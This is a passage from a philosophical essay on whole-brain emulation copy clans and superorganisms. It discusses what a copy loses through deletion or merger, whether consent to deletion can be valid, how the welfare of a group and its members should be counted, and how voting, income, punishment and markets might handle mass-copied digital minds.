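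Legal personhood doesn't correspond to agency either. Newborns and people in unresponsive states are legal persons, although they can't make contracts. Many animals that can feel pain are not legal persons, though some countries give them limited standing in court. A legislature could make the reactor clan a legal person without learning anything about its interests. The operators would then have to pay its debts and file the right documents before dissolving it.

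## What does a member lose by being deleted or merged?

When the operators dissolved the reactor clan, every copy moved to another team. A working superorganism would probably be harder on its members, because replacing tired copies with fresh ones would raise output. If a clan kept 1,000 copies running around the clock and replaced each one every hour, its operators would delete 24,000 copies a day, or nearly nine million a year.

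When an operator deletes many copies of an engineer, it is like a body shedding skin cells if the clan of copies is the only individual involved, but it may be killing on a vast scale if each copy is an individual. Both the clan and its members may be individuals. Unlike a skin cell, each copy has plans and memories, including all of the engineer's. So the comparison with cells works only if a copy loses very little when she is deleted.

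### An hour's work

At eight in the morning, an operator saves the state of the engineer, who has slept well and agreed to the day's plan. At nine the operator starts a copy, Ada, from that file and asks her to check the drawings for a pump. Ada remembers agreeing to the plan and says she still agrees with it. At ten she sends in her report and the operator deletes her. A minute later the operator starts Bea from the eight o'clock file and gives her another job. Bea remembers the good night's sleep, but she knows nothing about the pump.

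Ada is a spur, Hanson's term for a short-lived copy. He expects many spur tasks to take about an hour, as the spur experiences it. He predicts that emulations would see a spur's end as choosing not to remember a part of themselves, rather than as "death".

That forecast is about attitudes, which could be mistaken. Emulations who dreaded ending would get less of this work, so the relaxed view might spread even if spurs were dying.

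### Relation R

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument for the relaxed view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He thought that what matters in survival is a relation he called R, which Shulman quotes as "psychological connectedness and/or continuity, with the right cause". Shulman adds that perhaps any cause will do.

Connectedness is the holding of direct links between a mind at one time and a mind at another, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention. Continuity is the holding of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A woman of eighty may remember nothing from when she was ten, but she remembers being fifty, at fifty she remembered being thirty, and so on back to childhood. She is continuous with the ten-year-old but has few direct connections to her.

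Parfit used cases of fission to distinguish relation R from identity. Chalmers describes the standard case, in which the two halves of a person's brain go into different bodies and each continues to work well. The two resulting people are not identical to each other, so they cannot both be identical to the original. Yet the operation doesn't seem as bad as death, since each of them keeps many of the original person's traits. Parfit concluded that relation R matters and identity does not.

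Suppose a woman drinks too much at a party and wakes up with no memory of the evening. She has lost a few hours, but nobody thinks she died. After Ada is deleted, Bea still has everything the engineer had at eight o'clock and lacks only Ada's hour, about one part in 350,000 of a forty-year life. Shulman says that people who emphasise psychological similarity might consider the deletion no worse than forgetting the evening.

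But by the same reasoning, if Ada had worked for ten years before the operator deleted her and went back to the old file, the loss would resemble ten years of amnesia, which is a serious injury on almost any view.

### Descendants and siblings

The comparison with the party is flawed even when the copy runs for only an hour. The drinker's brain kept working all evening, so her beliefs in the morning come from her beliefs at midnight, but nothing Ada thought after nine contributed to Bea's mind. Ada and Bea are alike because both came from the same file, so they are what Shulman calls copy-siblings. If the operator had saved Ada's state at ten and started Bea from that, Bea would have been Ada's copy-descendant.

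Whether Ada at ten has relation R to Bea therefore depends on whether a chain of connections can run back to eight o'clock and then forward again. If it can, Ada loses an hour. If chains can only run forward, the engineer at eight has relation R to both copies, but Ada at ten has it to nobody in the future.

This explains why the plan can look harmless at eight and alarming at 9:59. At eight the engineer can look forward to a long series of descendants, and she expects to lose only the memory of some working hours. At 9:59 Ada has no descendants to look forward to, only siblings. That may comfort her if she cares about the engineer's work and character continuing. But if she was looking forward to seeing her sister on Sunday, Bea will do that instead.

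### A separate person in each copy

Chalmers's twin matches him exactly but is still someone else, which suggests that Ada loses far more than an hour. Chalmers develops the point by imagining that someone scans and emulates the brain of a man called Dave without damaging it. There are now two conscious beings, the original BioDave and the emulated DigiDave. BioDave will naturally think that he is Dave, and that Dave's friends and possessions are still his. If DigiDave is not Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how destroying BioDave could turn DigiDave into Dave.

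One answer is the closest-continuer theory, which holds that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to her. On this theory, DigiDave would be Dave only if BioDave no longer existed. Chalmers notes that some people will find it unacceptable for a person's survival to depend on what happens to somebody else.

Suppose instead that the operator starts Bea at half past nine, so that both copies are running when the operator deletes Ada. It would be odd to call this deletion amnesia, because nobody has forgotten anything. Bea never lived through Ada's hour, and Ada has no more experiences. It is hard to believe that starting Bea half an hour later would have made Ada much better off.

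Chalmers prefers the fission reply, on which Dave survives as both beings without being identical to either, though he is unsure. In a 2009 survey, 931 professional philosophers were asked about a teletransporter that destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact copy out of new matter. According to Chalmers, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and 31% that the traveller dies. The figures were 67% and 22% among those with a psychological theory of identity, and 12% and 70% among those who think that survival requires the same brain or organism. The traveller had one descendant and no siblings, so even those who thought the traveller survives might have thought that Ada dies.

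If Ada is a separate person, someone could still argue that the arrangement benefits her, since she would never have had her hour without it. That is at most a reason to be glad of the hour. Parents could say the same about a child, and we don't accept it as a reason to let them kill the child.

Deletion might be avoidable. Hanson says that retiring to a slow speed would be very cheap, since running costs are roughly proportional to speed. A job that uses a new spur every hour would produce 8,760 retirees in a year. At a millionth of human speed, together they would cost less than 1% as much to run as one emulation at human speed, but each would experience only about 32 seconds per calendar year. At a thousandth of human speed, each would experience almost nine hours per year, but by the end of the first year they would cost nearly nine times as much to run as the spur doing the job.

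Retirement would also defeat the purpose of some spurs. Hanson imagines a "safe", a sealed environment that lets out only a single yes or no. Suppose Ada knows a trade secret that proves a valve is dangerous. She and Bea each put a spur in the safe, Ada's spur explains the secret, and the safe reports only whether Bea's spur agrees. Bea then knows whether she would agree if she knew what Ada knows. The secret stays protected only if nobody can talk to Bea's spur afterwards.

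### Albert, Bob and Albob

A merger need not destroy any memories. Sotala and Valpola imagine linking two minds, Albert and Bob, until they become a single mind called Albob. Albob remembers doing what Albert did and what Bob did, so he may well feel that he is both of them.

If Albert and Bob merge into Albob, he cannot be strictly identical to both, because Albert and Bob would then have been the same person all along, and they were plainly two people. Sotala and Valpola describe some versions of the psychological theory on which Albob is both Albert and Bob, provided that he has their memories or, on a stricter version, that their original thought processes also continue. Other versions allow a person to continue only if nobody else has an equal claim to be the same person. On those versions, Albob might be a new person, and Albert and Bob might no longer exist.

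Parfit's approach doesn't require a choice, because relation R can hold between Albob and both Albert and Bob. But relation R comes in degrees, and the merger may weaken it. Albert was a cautious man who wanted to live by the sea. Albob has all of Albert's memories, but he also has Bob's memories of hating the sea, and Albob's mind isn't much like Albert's. When Ada is deleted, by contrast, the memories of her last hour are lost, but a mind almost exactly like hers carries on.

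How much a member loses in a merger therefore depends on who is merging. Two fresh copies of one engineer would lose little of their character, though they might lose their separate streams of experience, while a thousand strangers would lose a great deal. Sotala and Valpola expect the sense of having a unique identity to fade as more minds join. They compare such a mind to bacteria, which take in useful genes from one another without preserving a fixed genetic identity.

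Whether the merger is reversible matters too. If operators could separate Albob into Albert and Bob a week later, each with his old character, we would naturally say that neither had died. But anyone who thinks that Albob is a new person would have to say that the separation ended Albob's life.

Sotala and Valpola ask whether forcing someone to merge is equivalent to murder, and leave the question open. After a forced merger, Albob might insist that he is glad it happened. That would be poor evidence that Albert was not wronged, because Albob did not exist, or existed only in part, when someone overrode Albert's refusal.

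They also ask whether Albob must keep agreements that Albert and Bob made. A similar problem already arises with dissociative identity disorder, in which one person seems to have several personalities, and it is unclear whether a contract that one of them signs should bind the others. For debts, the law could avoid deciding who Albob is by copying its treatment of companies. When two companies merge, the combined company normally takes on their debts, since otherwise they could easily escape creditors by merging. If Albob borrowed money and then separated into Albert and Bob, a court could let the lender recover it from either man.

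Other obligations are harder to transfer. If Albert has promised to keep a friend's secret, he breaks the promise by merging, because Bob's half of the new mind will know the secret. If Albert had committed a robbery before merging, a court could not imprison him without imprisoning whatever remains of Bob. The court would also have to decide whether the robber still existed.

### Agreeing to be deleted

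The engineer agreed to Ada's deletion at eight o'clock, before Ada herself agreed. Whether the engineer's agreement counts depends on whether she and Ada are the same person. If they are, the engineer was deciding her own future. If they aren't, the engineer could no more agree on Ada's behalf than one twin could volunteer the other for a dangerous experiment. Ada's own agreement is safer to rely on, and she would have to be able to withdraw it until ten.

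Sotala and Valpola notice a similar problem with merging. Someone who wants at least one version of himself to survive unchanged could make a copy and let the copy merge with another mind. But if he instead has a strong instinct for self-preservation, the copy will have it too and will probably refuse to merge.

Shulman's example of someone with a good reason to agree to deletion is a soldier who would give her life for her country. He thinks she might be willing to do so a hundred million times, as long as other copies could take up her projects and commitments. Even if she thinks each deletion is a death, we usually respect a soldier's decision to die for a cause when she understands it and could have lived another way.

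Philosophers call wants shaped by a lack of options "adaptive preferences". A girl in a village where no girl goes to school may say that she doesn't want to go either, but we would be wrong to conclude that school would do her no good. If Ada has never known a copy who lasted more than an hour, she may be content with an hour for the same reason.

It matters how the engineer came to accept deletion. If she already held Parfit's view before she was scanned, and the operators chose her for that reason, she was more like a volunteer, because she formed the belief when she expected an ordinary life. Shulman also describes a more troubling method. Operators could put thousands or millions of copies through different kinds of training, keep the version that gave the best results, and delete the rest. They could use this method to make the copies more willing to be deleted. The final version would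 agree sincerely, but the operators would have got her agreement by discarding versions who might have refused. Unlike the fox, who fooled himself, she would have a preference produced by the people who benefit from it.

A defender of the clan can reply that nobody chooses where her motives come from. Most people fear death partly because ancestors who didn't fear it left fewer children. If we discount Ada's willingness to end because selection produced it, we should also discount our own reluctance to die. Armies train their recruits too, and we still accept that some soldiers truly volunteer.

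This reply shows that a preference can be authentic even if selection or training produced it. But Ada might still give hers up if she knew where it came from and had a real alternative. The operators could test this by telling her the history and offering her a comfortable retirement at a slow speed. Her refusal would be much weaker evidence if she were a copy from the training programme than if she were the engineer who was always a Parfitian, since thorough training would also prepare her to turn the offer down.

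How good a member's consent needs to be depends on what she is giving up. Willingness that comes from training might be enough to justify deletion if it only means losing the memory of an hour, but it is a weak defence if deletion kills her.

Pressure can also come from the market. Hanson expects wages to fall close to the cost of an emulation's hardware, so a spur who changed her mind at 9:59 might be unable to afford a second hour. He thinks emulations would usually have a right to suicide, but that is different from a right to continue existing. Sotala and Valpola ask whether the law should restrict merging if minds willing to merge gain such an advantage at work that everyone else feels forced to merge too.

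### In favour of the hivemind

*In Defence of the Hivemind Society* (Danaher and Petersen, 2020) argues that losing one's separateness could be an improvement, whereas the discussion so far has assumed that it is bad or at best harmless. In a hivemind in the broad sense, individual agents form a further agent with some moral significance, and keep their own moral significance. In the narrow sense, the members have dissolved into the collective, cannot be recovered from it and have no moral value of their own. Danaher and Petersen see this as a difference of degree, and focus on defending the narrow kind because it is the harder case. They imagine that a collective like the Borg, the *Star Trek* villains who absorb people by force, arrives on Earth but lets everyone choose whether to join.

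Danaher and Petersen first argue that we should be open to the idea. In the late 1700s, a white man in Europe would probably have endorsed slavery, torture and the denial of legal rights to women. Since moral views have changed so much, our commitment to individualism may also be wrong. They add that this commitment is fairly recent and strongest in the West. This is a good reason to consider hiveminds seriously. But each of these changes gave individuals more protection against the groups and institutions around them, so the history supports individualism at least as much as it casts doubt on it.

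They then describe goods that a hivemind might provide. One is intimacy, since two people who shared experiences directly would have no mental barrier between them. Critics may say that intimacy requires two separate people. Danaher and Petersen reply that some separateness could remain, and that lovers and friends already try to get past each other's exteriors, so complete merger may only take this further. This reply works for a partial merger but not for a full one, because a fully merged Albob would have no other person to be close to.

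Another argument for merging is that it could help minds achieve more. Finding a cure for cancer matters much more than which individual finds it, and modern research already needs large teams whose members may not each understand the whole result. But this mainly supports closer cooperation, which is possible without dissolving a team's members.

Danaher and Petersen also think a hivemind could make people more impartial. Parfit reported that he felt less imprisoned in himself once he stopped believing that his identity was a deep further fact, and some Buddhist traditions hold that attachment to the self causes greed, pride and suffering. A hivemind might go further by removing the distinction between one person's interests and another's. However, a mind that looks after all its parts may not be generous to anyone outside it.

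Finally, they argue that a meaningful life does not require a separate self. A collective could feel pleasure, discover truths and create beauty. By joining it, people could become part of something larger that outlives them, as companies already outlive their founders.

The case for individuality that they take most seriously comes from the philosophers Christine Korsgaard and Tim Christie. Korsgaard argues that because each of us has conflicting motives but only one body to act with, we must settle on one plan from a single point of view. She concludes that we need to think of ourselves as unified agents, whatever the metaphysical facts about identity are. Christie adds that human beings, unlike the bees in a hive, are physically separate organisms, and that our moral practices depend on this. He finds it hard even to imagine the morality of a society with shared experiences.

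Danaher and Petersen's best reply is that these facts could change. Korsgaard and Christie both accept that their arguments depend on what technology can do, and emulations would not be separate organisms and would have separate bodies only if someone supplied them. If Albob has to settle on one plan, then by Korsgaard's reasoning he needs unity just as Albert once did.

They also offer the philosopher Galen Strawson as a living counterexample, because he reports experiencing his life as a series of short-lived selves with no strong connection between them. His example might make Ada's hour seem less unusual, but it supports merger less, because someone can feel unconnected to his own past and still be quite separate from other people.

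The individualist's best answer is that even if technology removed the need for separate people, getting rid of them would still be harmful. Albert has a life of his own before the merger, and if the narrow kind of hivemind dissolves him, he doesn't get to enjoy what it achieves. The same objection applies to the promise of a longer life. Danaher and Petersen themselves compare joining such a hivemind to voluntary euthanasia, though they add that parts of the person, including some of her sentience, would continue in the collective.

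They make that comparison in answer to the objection that nobody can validly agree to join a hivemind, just as nobody can validly agree to become a slave. Slavery is so bad, they say, because slaves keep their sense of individuality but lose their freedom. Someone who joins a hivemind would either keep enough individuality to leave, and should then be free to leave, or would no longer exist as an individual who could be unfree. They advise people to try milder forms before doing anything irreversible.

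That answer may cover the linked emulations in case C, but it does not cover the clan in case B, whose members exchange messages and remain as distinct as any colleagues. If Ada cannot refuse at 9:59, she is still an individual but is not free, which is the condition Danaher and Petersen object to in slavery.

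## How should the claims of the whole and its members be counted?

Suppose that linking 1,000 emulations creates a group subject and that the members stay conscious too, as Roelofs thinks they could. The members would like an hour's rest, but the group would do better if they kept working. To choose fairly, the operators need to know how much welfare is at stake on each side. Adding the group's welfare to its members' may count some of it twice if the group shares their experiences.

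### One pain, two minds

In *Artificial Sentience and the Ethics of Connected Minds*, Sebo describes joint work with Roelofs on directly connected minds. They call minds combined when two or more have some of the very same mental states, because the minds overlap or one consists of others.

If Ada burns her hand and a link causes a matching pain in Bea, there are two pains and both count. But if they share a single pain, we could count it once, because there is one experience, or twice, because two subjects are suffering. Sebo leans towards counting it once, though he finds the question hard.

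Counting a shared pain once can seem unfair. Suppose Ada and Bea share only the sensations from one robotic hand, and a door slams on it. An operator has time to relieve either their shared pain, which has a severity of 10, or the pains of two unconnected emulations, which have a severity of 6 each. If we count the shared pain once, the operator should help the other two, because their pains total 12. Yet Ada and Bea are each in worse pain than either of the others.

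Counting both the whole and its members has stranger results. A person would still be conscious if she lost one neuron, so some philosophers argue that everything in her brain except that neuron is already a conscious subject. The same argument applies to every other neuron, so each of us would be billions of overlapping subjects. If we counted a pain once for each subject who feels it, a headache in a large brain would be worse than an equally intense one in a small brain, because the large brain would contain more subjects.

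Copying raises a similar problem. David Lewis suggested in 1976 that when one person is going to divide into two, both people exist from the start and share a stage of their lives. The philosophers Briggs and Nolan pointed out in 2015 that this seems to make the person's welfare before the division matter twice as much. On this view, if an engineer had a toothache just before someone turned her into 1,000 copies, the toothache would count 1,000 times. Counting experiences rather than people avoids this, since there is only one toothache.

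The Hogan twins suggest a way to reconcile these judgments. If they really shared a taste that only one of them liked, the good or bad lay in each girl's reaction, not in the taste itself. The same may be true of the crushed hand. Ada and Bea share a sensation, but Ada's dread of missing a deadline and Bea's memory of an earlier accident are separate. If most of the badness lies in such reactions, counting each experience once still gives nearly two people's worth of suffering. But subjects that overlap almost completely have hardly any separate reactions to add.

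This solution depends on how pain works. If a pain is unpleasant in itself, whatever else is going on in the mind, Ada and Bea's suffering is mostly shared. Counting it once still seems to give it too little weight. The philosopher Javier-Castellanos objects that pains are bad only because they are bad for the beings who feel them, so focusing on the pains is a mistake. That objection is much weaker if the separate reactions matter most.

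### A thousand members and a whole

Suppose that each of the 1,000 linked members has a welfare of 10, and the whole has a welfare of w. Let s be the part of w that comes from experiences the whole shares with its members. For simplicity, the members share no experiences with one another, and we can measure everyone's welfare on one scale. The table compares four ways to calculate the total.

| Rule | Total | If w = 10 and nothing is shared | If w = 10,000 and everything is shared |
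|---|---|---|---|
| Members only | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Whole only | w | 10 | 10,000 |
| Sum | 10,000 + w | 10,010 | 20,000 |
| Shared experiences once | 10,000 + w − s | 10,010 | 10,000 |

A good rule should not let anyone raise the total just by regrouping the members. The sum fails this test. Suppose the whole shares all its members' experiences, so the total is 20,000. The members also form ten teams of 100, and someone claims that each team is a subject that shares its members' experiences too. Each team would have a welfare of 1,000, so the total would rise to 30,000, although nobody would feel anything new.

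Reducing Suffering's *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation* similarly asks whether, if all the people in China formed a mind, "China minus one person" would be another mind with its own ethical weight. The linked group contains 1,000 subgroups that each leave out one member. If each subgroup were a subject with a welfare of 9,990, together they would add 9,990,000 to the sum.

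Counting only the whole also fails. If w is 10, the operators can raise the total from 10 to 10,000 by cutting the links, even if no member becomes any happier, because the members then count as individuals again.

Counting only the members passes the test, as long as we agree on who the members are. But it leaves out any suffering that only the whole feels. A whole need not feel the same way as its parts, especially if it has many small parts. If w were −12,000 and nothing were shared, the operators would be running a group with more misery than happiness, but counting only the members would still give a total of 10,000.

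The rule that counts each shared experience once passes the test and includes the whole's own suffering. Under this rule, a new group adds to the total only if it feels something that nobody else feels. The rule is therefore the best of the four if the whole is a subject, but applying it requires knowing s. The operators might not be able to tell whether the whole was sharing its members' satisfaction or had a separate but similar satisfaction of its own.

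The rule also has a disputed consequence. Suppose two members each need a painful repair, and the operators could temporarily join their minds so that they share a single pain. If we count that pain once, and nothing else about their suffering changes, joining their minds halves the total. Some people would call that a real improvement, while others would say that two people still go through the repair.

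### Identical copies

The copies in case B exchange messages but share no experiences. However, 1,000 newly made copies in identical surroundings might all be in the same state at the same moment. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two brains in identical states have two experiences or one experience with two physical bases. He calls these views Duplication and Unification, and defends Duplication.

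One of Bostrom's arguments against Unification is ethical. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would create no additional pain. And if the universe is infinite, which Bostrom considers likely, chance has almost certainly produced every possible human brain state somewhere. Unification would then imply that nothing we do could cause any pain or pleasure. Your brain might even stop producing experience tonight because it had entered a series of states that once occurred in a distant galaxy.

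He also argues that Unification would undermine scientific evidence. Astronomers measure the radiation left over from the Big Bang at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, some observers mistakenly get 3.1, but far more get 2.7, which is why a reading of 2.7 is good evidence. If each possible experience existed only once, the mistaken readings would be as common as the correct ones.

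These arguments show how much we would have to give up to accept Unification, but not what makes two identical experiences distinct. Bostrom looks for an answer by imagining a mind that runs on a computer made of copper wires. Engineers slide a thin insulator lengthwise through every component, then pull the halves apart, which leaves two computers running the same program. Bostrom thinks the second mind appears when the insulator goes in, because from then on each half could respond to different inputs. Doubrovinski's test for separate individuals relies on much the same idea.

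Bostrom then considers a computer whose parts each give the right output 99% of the time but, by luck, all work correctly throughout one run. With less and less reliable parts, the computer eventually becomes a collection of random events that happens to mimic a mind. Bostrom finds it implausible that experience would vanish at one precise level of reliability. He suggests that its quantity would fall gradually, so a system could produce, say, 0.85 of a mind.

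If the quantity of a person's pain fell from 1 unit to 0.3, it would feel exactly the same to them. There would be less of it, just as there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two people do. Alternatively, we could say it is indeterminate whether the unreliable computer is running the mind at all. Bostrom thinks fractional quantities could make our concept of a mind more precise in such cases. But they would be hard to act on, since someone with 0.3 units of agony would beg for relief as desperately as someone with a full unit.

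Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold that two runs of the same program produce twice as much experience as one. On this view, operators have another easy way to raise the total. If they ran a happy clan on three sets of machines at once as a precaution against faults, they would triple its welfare, although no member could tell. Counting each experience once therefore prevents anyone from inflating the total by relabelling groups, but if Bostrom and Shulman's view is correct, it doesn't prevent operators from inflating the total by adding hardware.

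### Between one and 201

Sometimes there may be no correct number of subjects to count. *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons* (Schwitzgebel and Nelson, 2023) adapts an example from Ann Leckie's novel *Ancillary Justice*. Aleph, a computer in orbit, is in constant contact with 200 humanoid robots on the planet below. If Aleph does all the thinking, there is one mind. If the robots do it all and Aleph only relays messages, there are 200. If Aleph and the robots all think for themselves and send each other simple messages, there are 201, or 202 if the whole system also has a mind.

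Now suppose the links are fast and rich, but not quite enough to make the system a single mind. A robot forms a plan of strength 3.4 to pick one flower, just as a plan of strength 2.6 to pick another arrives from Aleph. The robot picks the first flower because the stronger plan wins, wherever it came from. This is neither clearly a robot disobeying Aleph nor clearly one mind choosing between two options. Schwitzgebel and Nelson argue that if engineers added connections one at a time, we would have no reason to expect any single connection to turn 201 minds into one.

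Gradual changes can have sudden results, as when cooling water freezes, but Schwitzgebel and Nelson see no reason to think that every linked system would change suddenly, let alone exactly where the number of minds changes.

A more serious reply is that experience cannot be indefinite, since either there is something it is like to be a particular robot or there isn't. On this view, two systems could behave almost identically and say the same things about themselves even if one contained 201 streams of experience and the other only one. Schwitzgebel and Nelson find that implausible. Supporters of integrated information theory would accept it, because its exclusion postulate already implies such abrupt differences.

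The number of people in a system affects how many die if someone destroys it. If a robot throws herself into a volcano on Aleph's instructions, the number also affects whether one person has killed herself at another's command or one person has given up something like a limb. In a later paper, *When Counting Conscious Subjects*, Schwitzgebel and Nelson ask whether an entity could be indeterminate between one subject and seventeen. This differs from Bostrom's fractions, since 0.85 of a mind is a definite amount. It doesn't follow that we should count such an entity as nine subjects.

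Schwitzgebel imagines a being that can split into a hundred copies and later merge again. He suggests that we might treat it as one person for some purposes and give it more weight for others. The law already draws sharp lines that don't exist in nature, such as a voting age of eighteen. People mature gradually, but officials need a clear rule for who can vote.

### Beings with very large claims

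In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) define a super-beneficiary as a being that gets more well-being than a human would from the same resources. They define a super-patient as a being with superhuman moral status, whose interests count for more than a human's even when it stands to gain no more than the human does.

A copy clan could have very large claims even if no member had an unusually large claim on its own. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to keep one human alive for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. That energy would support 120 months of life instead of one, which is a strong reason to give it to the digital minds when energy is scarce.

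A merged group might be a super-beneficiary if welfare rises faster than resource use as minds get larger. If welfare rises more slowly, many small minds would produce more of it from the same resources. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that human-sized minds happen to be the most efficient. Someone who wanted only to maximise welfare might therefore have a reason to merge the members or to break them into smaller minds, depending on how welfare changes with size.

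Whether super-patients are possible is more controversial. Schwitzgebel notes that we don't give more consideration to people who feel more joy and suffering than others. There may be a threshold above which everyone has equal moral status. If so, a merged mind with a thousand times a human's capacities might still have only one person's status.

People who reject utilitarianism also face a version of the problem. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if digital minds could copy themselves quickly, ordinary commitments to equal votes, equal benefits and freedom to reproduce could be enough to give them most of the power and money.

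### Votes

If every copy gets a vote, anyone who can afford enough hardware can buy an election. In a town with 10,000 voters, a candidate could win by making 10,001 copies of herself. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, we must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the creator might have to share her vote with her copies, so that a clan of 1,000 would have one vote.

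If a clan of 1,000 copies of one person shared a single vote, new copies would lose little, since they would nearly always vote the same way. But twenty years later, one of them might have a family and belong to a different party from the rest. She would be at least as distinct from her fellow copies as most people are from their sisters, yet she would have only a thousandth of a vote. If the clan cast its vote as a block, 501 copies could decide it and the other 499 would have no effect. Clans would also have a reason to change a few of each copy's memories and register the copies as unrelated people, so that each got a full vote.

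One compromise would give each copy a full vote after eighteen years. These would have to be calendar years, because a copy running at 1,000 times human speed would experience eighteen years in under a week. Even then, a patient clan could create voters for a distant election, so the state would also have to limit copying.

Bostrom and Shulman say the law might restrict the political power of illegal copies even though they have the same moral status as other minds. This would remove a motive for making them, but it would also penalize the copies for something their creator did.

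In the interview *Jeff Sebo on digital minds*, Sebo says how many votes connected minds should get depends on what voting is for. If we vote to combine different perspectives, 1,000 copies who reason alike add little to what one of them could tell us. If we vote to add up preferences, their agreement is no reason to give their votes less weight.

Sebo also distinguishes participants in a decision from stakeholders, whose interests others must consider. A group subject could be a stakeholder without having a vote. Giving it a vote as well as its members would often count the same opinions twice, as if a company could vote alongside its shareholders.

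### Income and reproduction

An equal basic income has the same weakness as an equal vote. Suppose a country of one million people pays each of them $1,000 a month, and a clan then makes nine million copies of its members. The same budget now pays everyone $100, which might be enough for an emulation but not for a human. Giving the money to whoever benefits most would be even worse for humans because, according to Shulman and Bostrom, the state would pay for a year of a digital mind's life rather than a day of a human's.

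Paying each clan a single income of $1,000 would protect the budget, but in a clan of 1,000 each copy would get $1. A copy who wanted to leave might be unable to pay for her own hardware, and her operators could take advantage of that.

A basic income would be hard to maintain without limiting reproduction. Shulman and Bostrom imagine humans with the same abilities. If people could make a baby every few minutes from garden waste, societies would probably restrict it. The state could require parents to post a bond large enough to meet a child's needs, or issue a limited number of permits.

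For emulations, the details would matter a great deal. A bond that covered only a copy's planned lifetime would be cheapest for copies the operators meant to delete after an hour. If permits limited how many copies could run at once, a clan could replace every member each hour without needing another permit. If each new copy needed a permit, the operators would have a reason to keep existing copies running. Rich clans might buy up the permits, but this rule would still be better for members like Ada. Shulman and Bostrom argue that a mind that could live long but faces an early death may have an especially strong claim to the resources to continue.

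### Punishment and compensation

Courts would have trouble deterring a superorganism. If the operators are going to delete Ada, one of its members, in a minute, a threat to imprison her will mean little to her. Bostrom and Shulman suggest aiming penalties at the group's goals or at its creators instead. The threat of a court halting construction for a year would probably influence a clan that would sacrifice any number of members for its reactor.

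That penalty would also hurt people waiting for the electricity, and a rival firm could profit by tricking one copy into committing a crime. Penalizing the creators would do little if they were bankrupt or dead. Bostrom and Shulman add that such groups could spread across several countries, making it hard for any one state to stop them.

They also suggest that related copies could share responsibility, just as we hold people responsible for what they did earlier in their lives. The comparison works if the engineer plans a theft at eight and then makes copies to carry it out, because the copies all remember deciding to do it. It is much weaker if Ada thinks of the theft at half past nine, because Bea comes from the eight o'clock file and had no part in the decision. Bea might have done the same in Ada's place, but we don't punish one identical twin for what the other did.

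Sebo discusses a similar problem within one person, whose "night-self" does something that the "day-self" would never do. He thinks the day-self may not be to blame but may still have to apologise, as a new president might for a predecessor's actions. Similarly, a court could make the clan compensate Ada's victim from its shared funds without punishing Bea. The court would also need the power to recover money from members, or the clan could empty those funds before each crime.

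### If nobody knows whether the whole matters

The operators would probably not know whether the group was a moral patient. Sebo thinks we should give some consideration to anything with a non-negligible chance of mattering. He points out that drunk driving is wrong even if the chance of killing someone is only one in a thousand.

Suppose the members' welfare totals 10,000 units and the whole has probability p of being a moral patient. If we count shared experiences once, the expected total is 10,000 + p(w − s), where w is the whole's welfare and s is the part it shares with its members. If p is 10% and the whole has 10 units that no member shares, it adds 1 unit. But a 1% chance that it has ten million units of its own adds 100,000. If only expected welfare mattered, the operators could then have a reason to sacrifice every member for the whole, even though it probably feels nothing.

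Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. This would be almost ideal from a utilitarian point of view, and humans could still do extremely well if digital minds had made the world vastly richer. The operators could similarly set aside a small share of their resources for the whole's possible interests, for example by saving a record of the members and their links before dissolving the group. Such a compromise would not help them decide whether a member should die for the group, because they can't divide her life between the two sides.

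Counting only the whole is the riskiest rule when the operators are unsure whether the whole is a moral patient, because if it isn't, they will have ignored everyone who is. Counting only the members could also go badly wrong, but only if the whole feels a great deal that they don't. The case for limiting votes and copying rests on what members can do, whether or not the whole has interests. The case for making the clan pay compensation doesn't depend on its having interests either, only on its ability to own property and act as a group. But a demand that Ada die for the clan's own good would be justified only if the clan were a moral patient and would lose enough by her survival to outweigh her life.

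## Would superorganisms come to dominate a digital economy?

Rules about what a superorganism may own or vote on matter little if superorganisms are rare. Shulman argues that in an unregulated market, they would probably make up most of the emulation population. Hanson agrees that competition would push emulations' wages very low, but in *Shulman On Superorgs* he argues that ordinary contracts would achieve most of what Shulman expects shared values to achieve. Emulations do not exist, so both reason from economics and the history of human organisations.

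### Working only at one's best

Shulman's argument starts with repeatedly restarting a worker from her most productive state. He thinks this might multiply output severalfold for any task that takes less than about an hour. Suppose the engineer checks 12 drawings an hour during the two best hours of her day and 8 an hour during the next six, then rests and sleeps for the other sixteen. If her hardware runs all day, she averages 3 drawings an hour. A succession of copies started from her best state would average 12.

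Hanson replies that an employer could get this gain through a contract. Before anyone copies her, the engineer can agree that each copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay for its hardware. He compares the copies to farmers, who have long faced starvation when their land did not produce enough food. The market would favour people who accept such terms peacefully, but he thinks accepting them requires much less than devotion to a superorganism.

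A contract might not secure the same quality of work as devotion. A copy who regrets the deal could check her last few drawings carelessly, whereas a devoted copy would still want the reactor to be safe. But the employer could have another copy recheck a sample, which would cost little compared with a fourfold gain. Hanson seems right about this step, because nearly all of the gain comes from the copying rather than the devotion.

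### Training by trial and deletion

Restarting workers at their best raises output only once. Shulman expects larger gains from training experiments in which operators keep the best of many copies and delete the rest, because each experiment can build on the last. Operators could also alter an emulation's software to imitate the effects of drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Most alterations would probably leave her impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make her more productive. If each generation were 2% more productive than the one before, seventy generations would bring another fourfold gain, and productivity could keep rising after that.

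Some of these discoveries would depend on quirks of one person's brain. A teaching method that worked on everybody would soon spread to the superorganism's competitors, but they couldn't use a method that worked only on copies of the engineer to train their own workers. Shulman therefore thinks that the more idiosyncratic the discoveries are, the greater the superorganism's lasting advantage.

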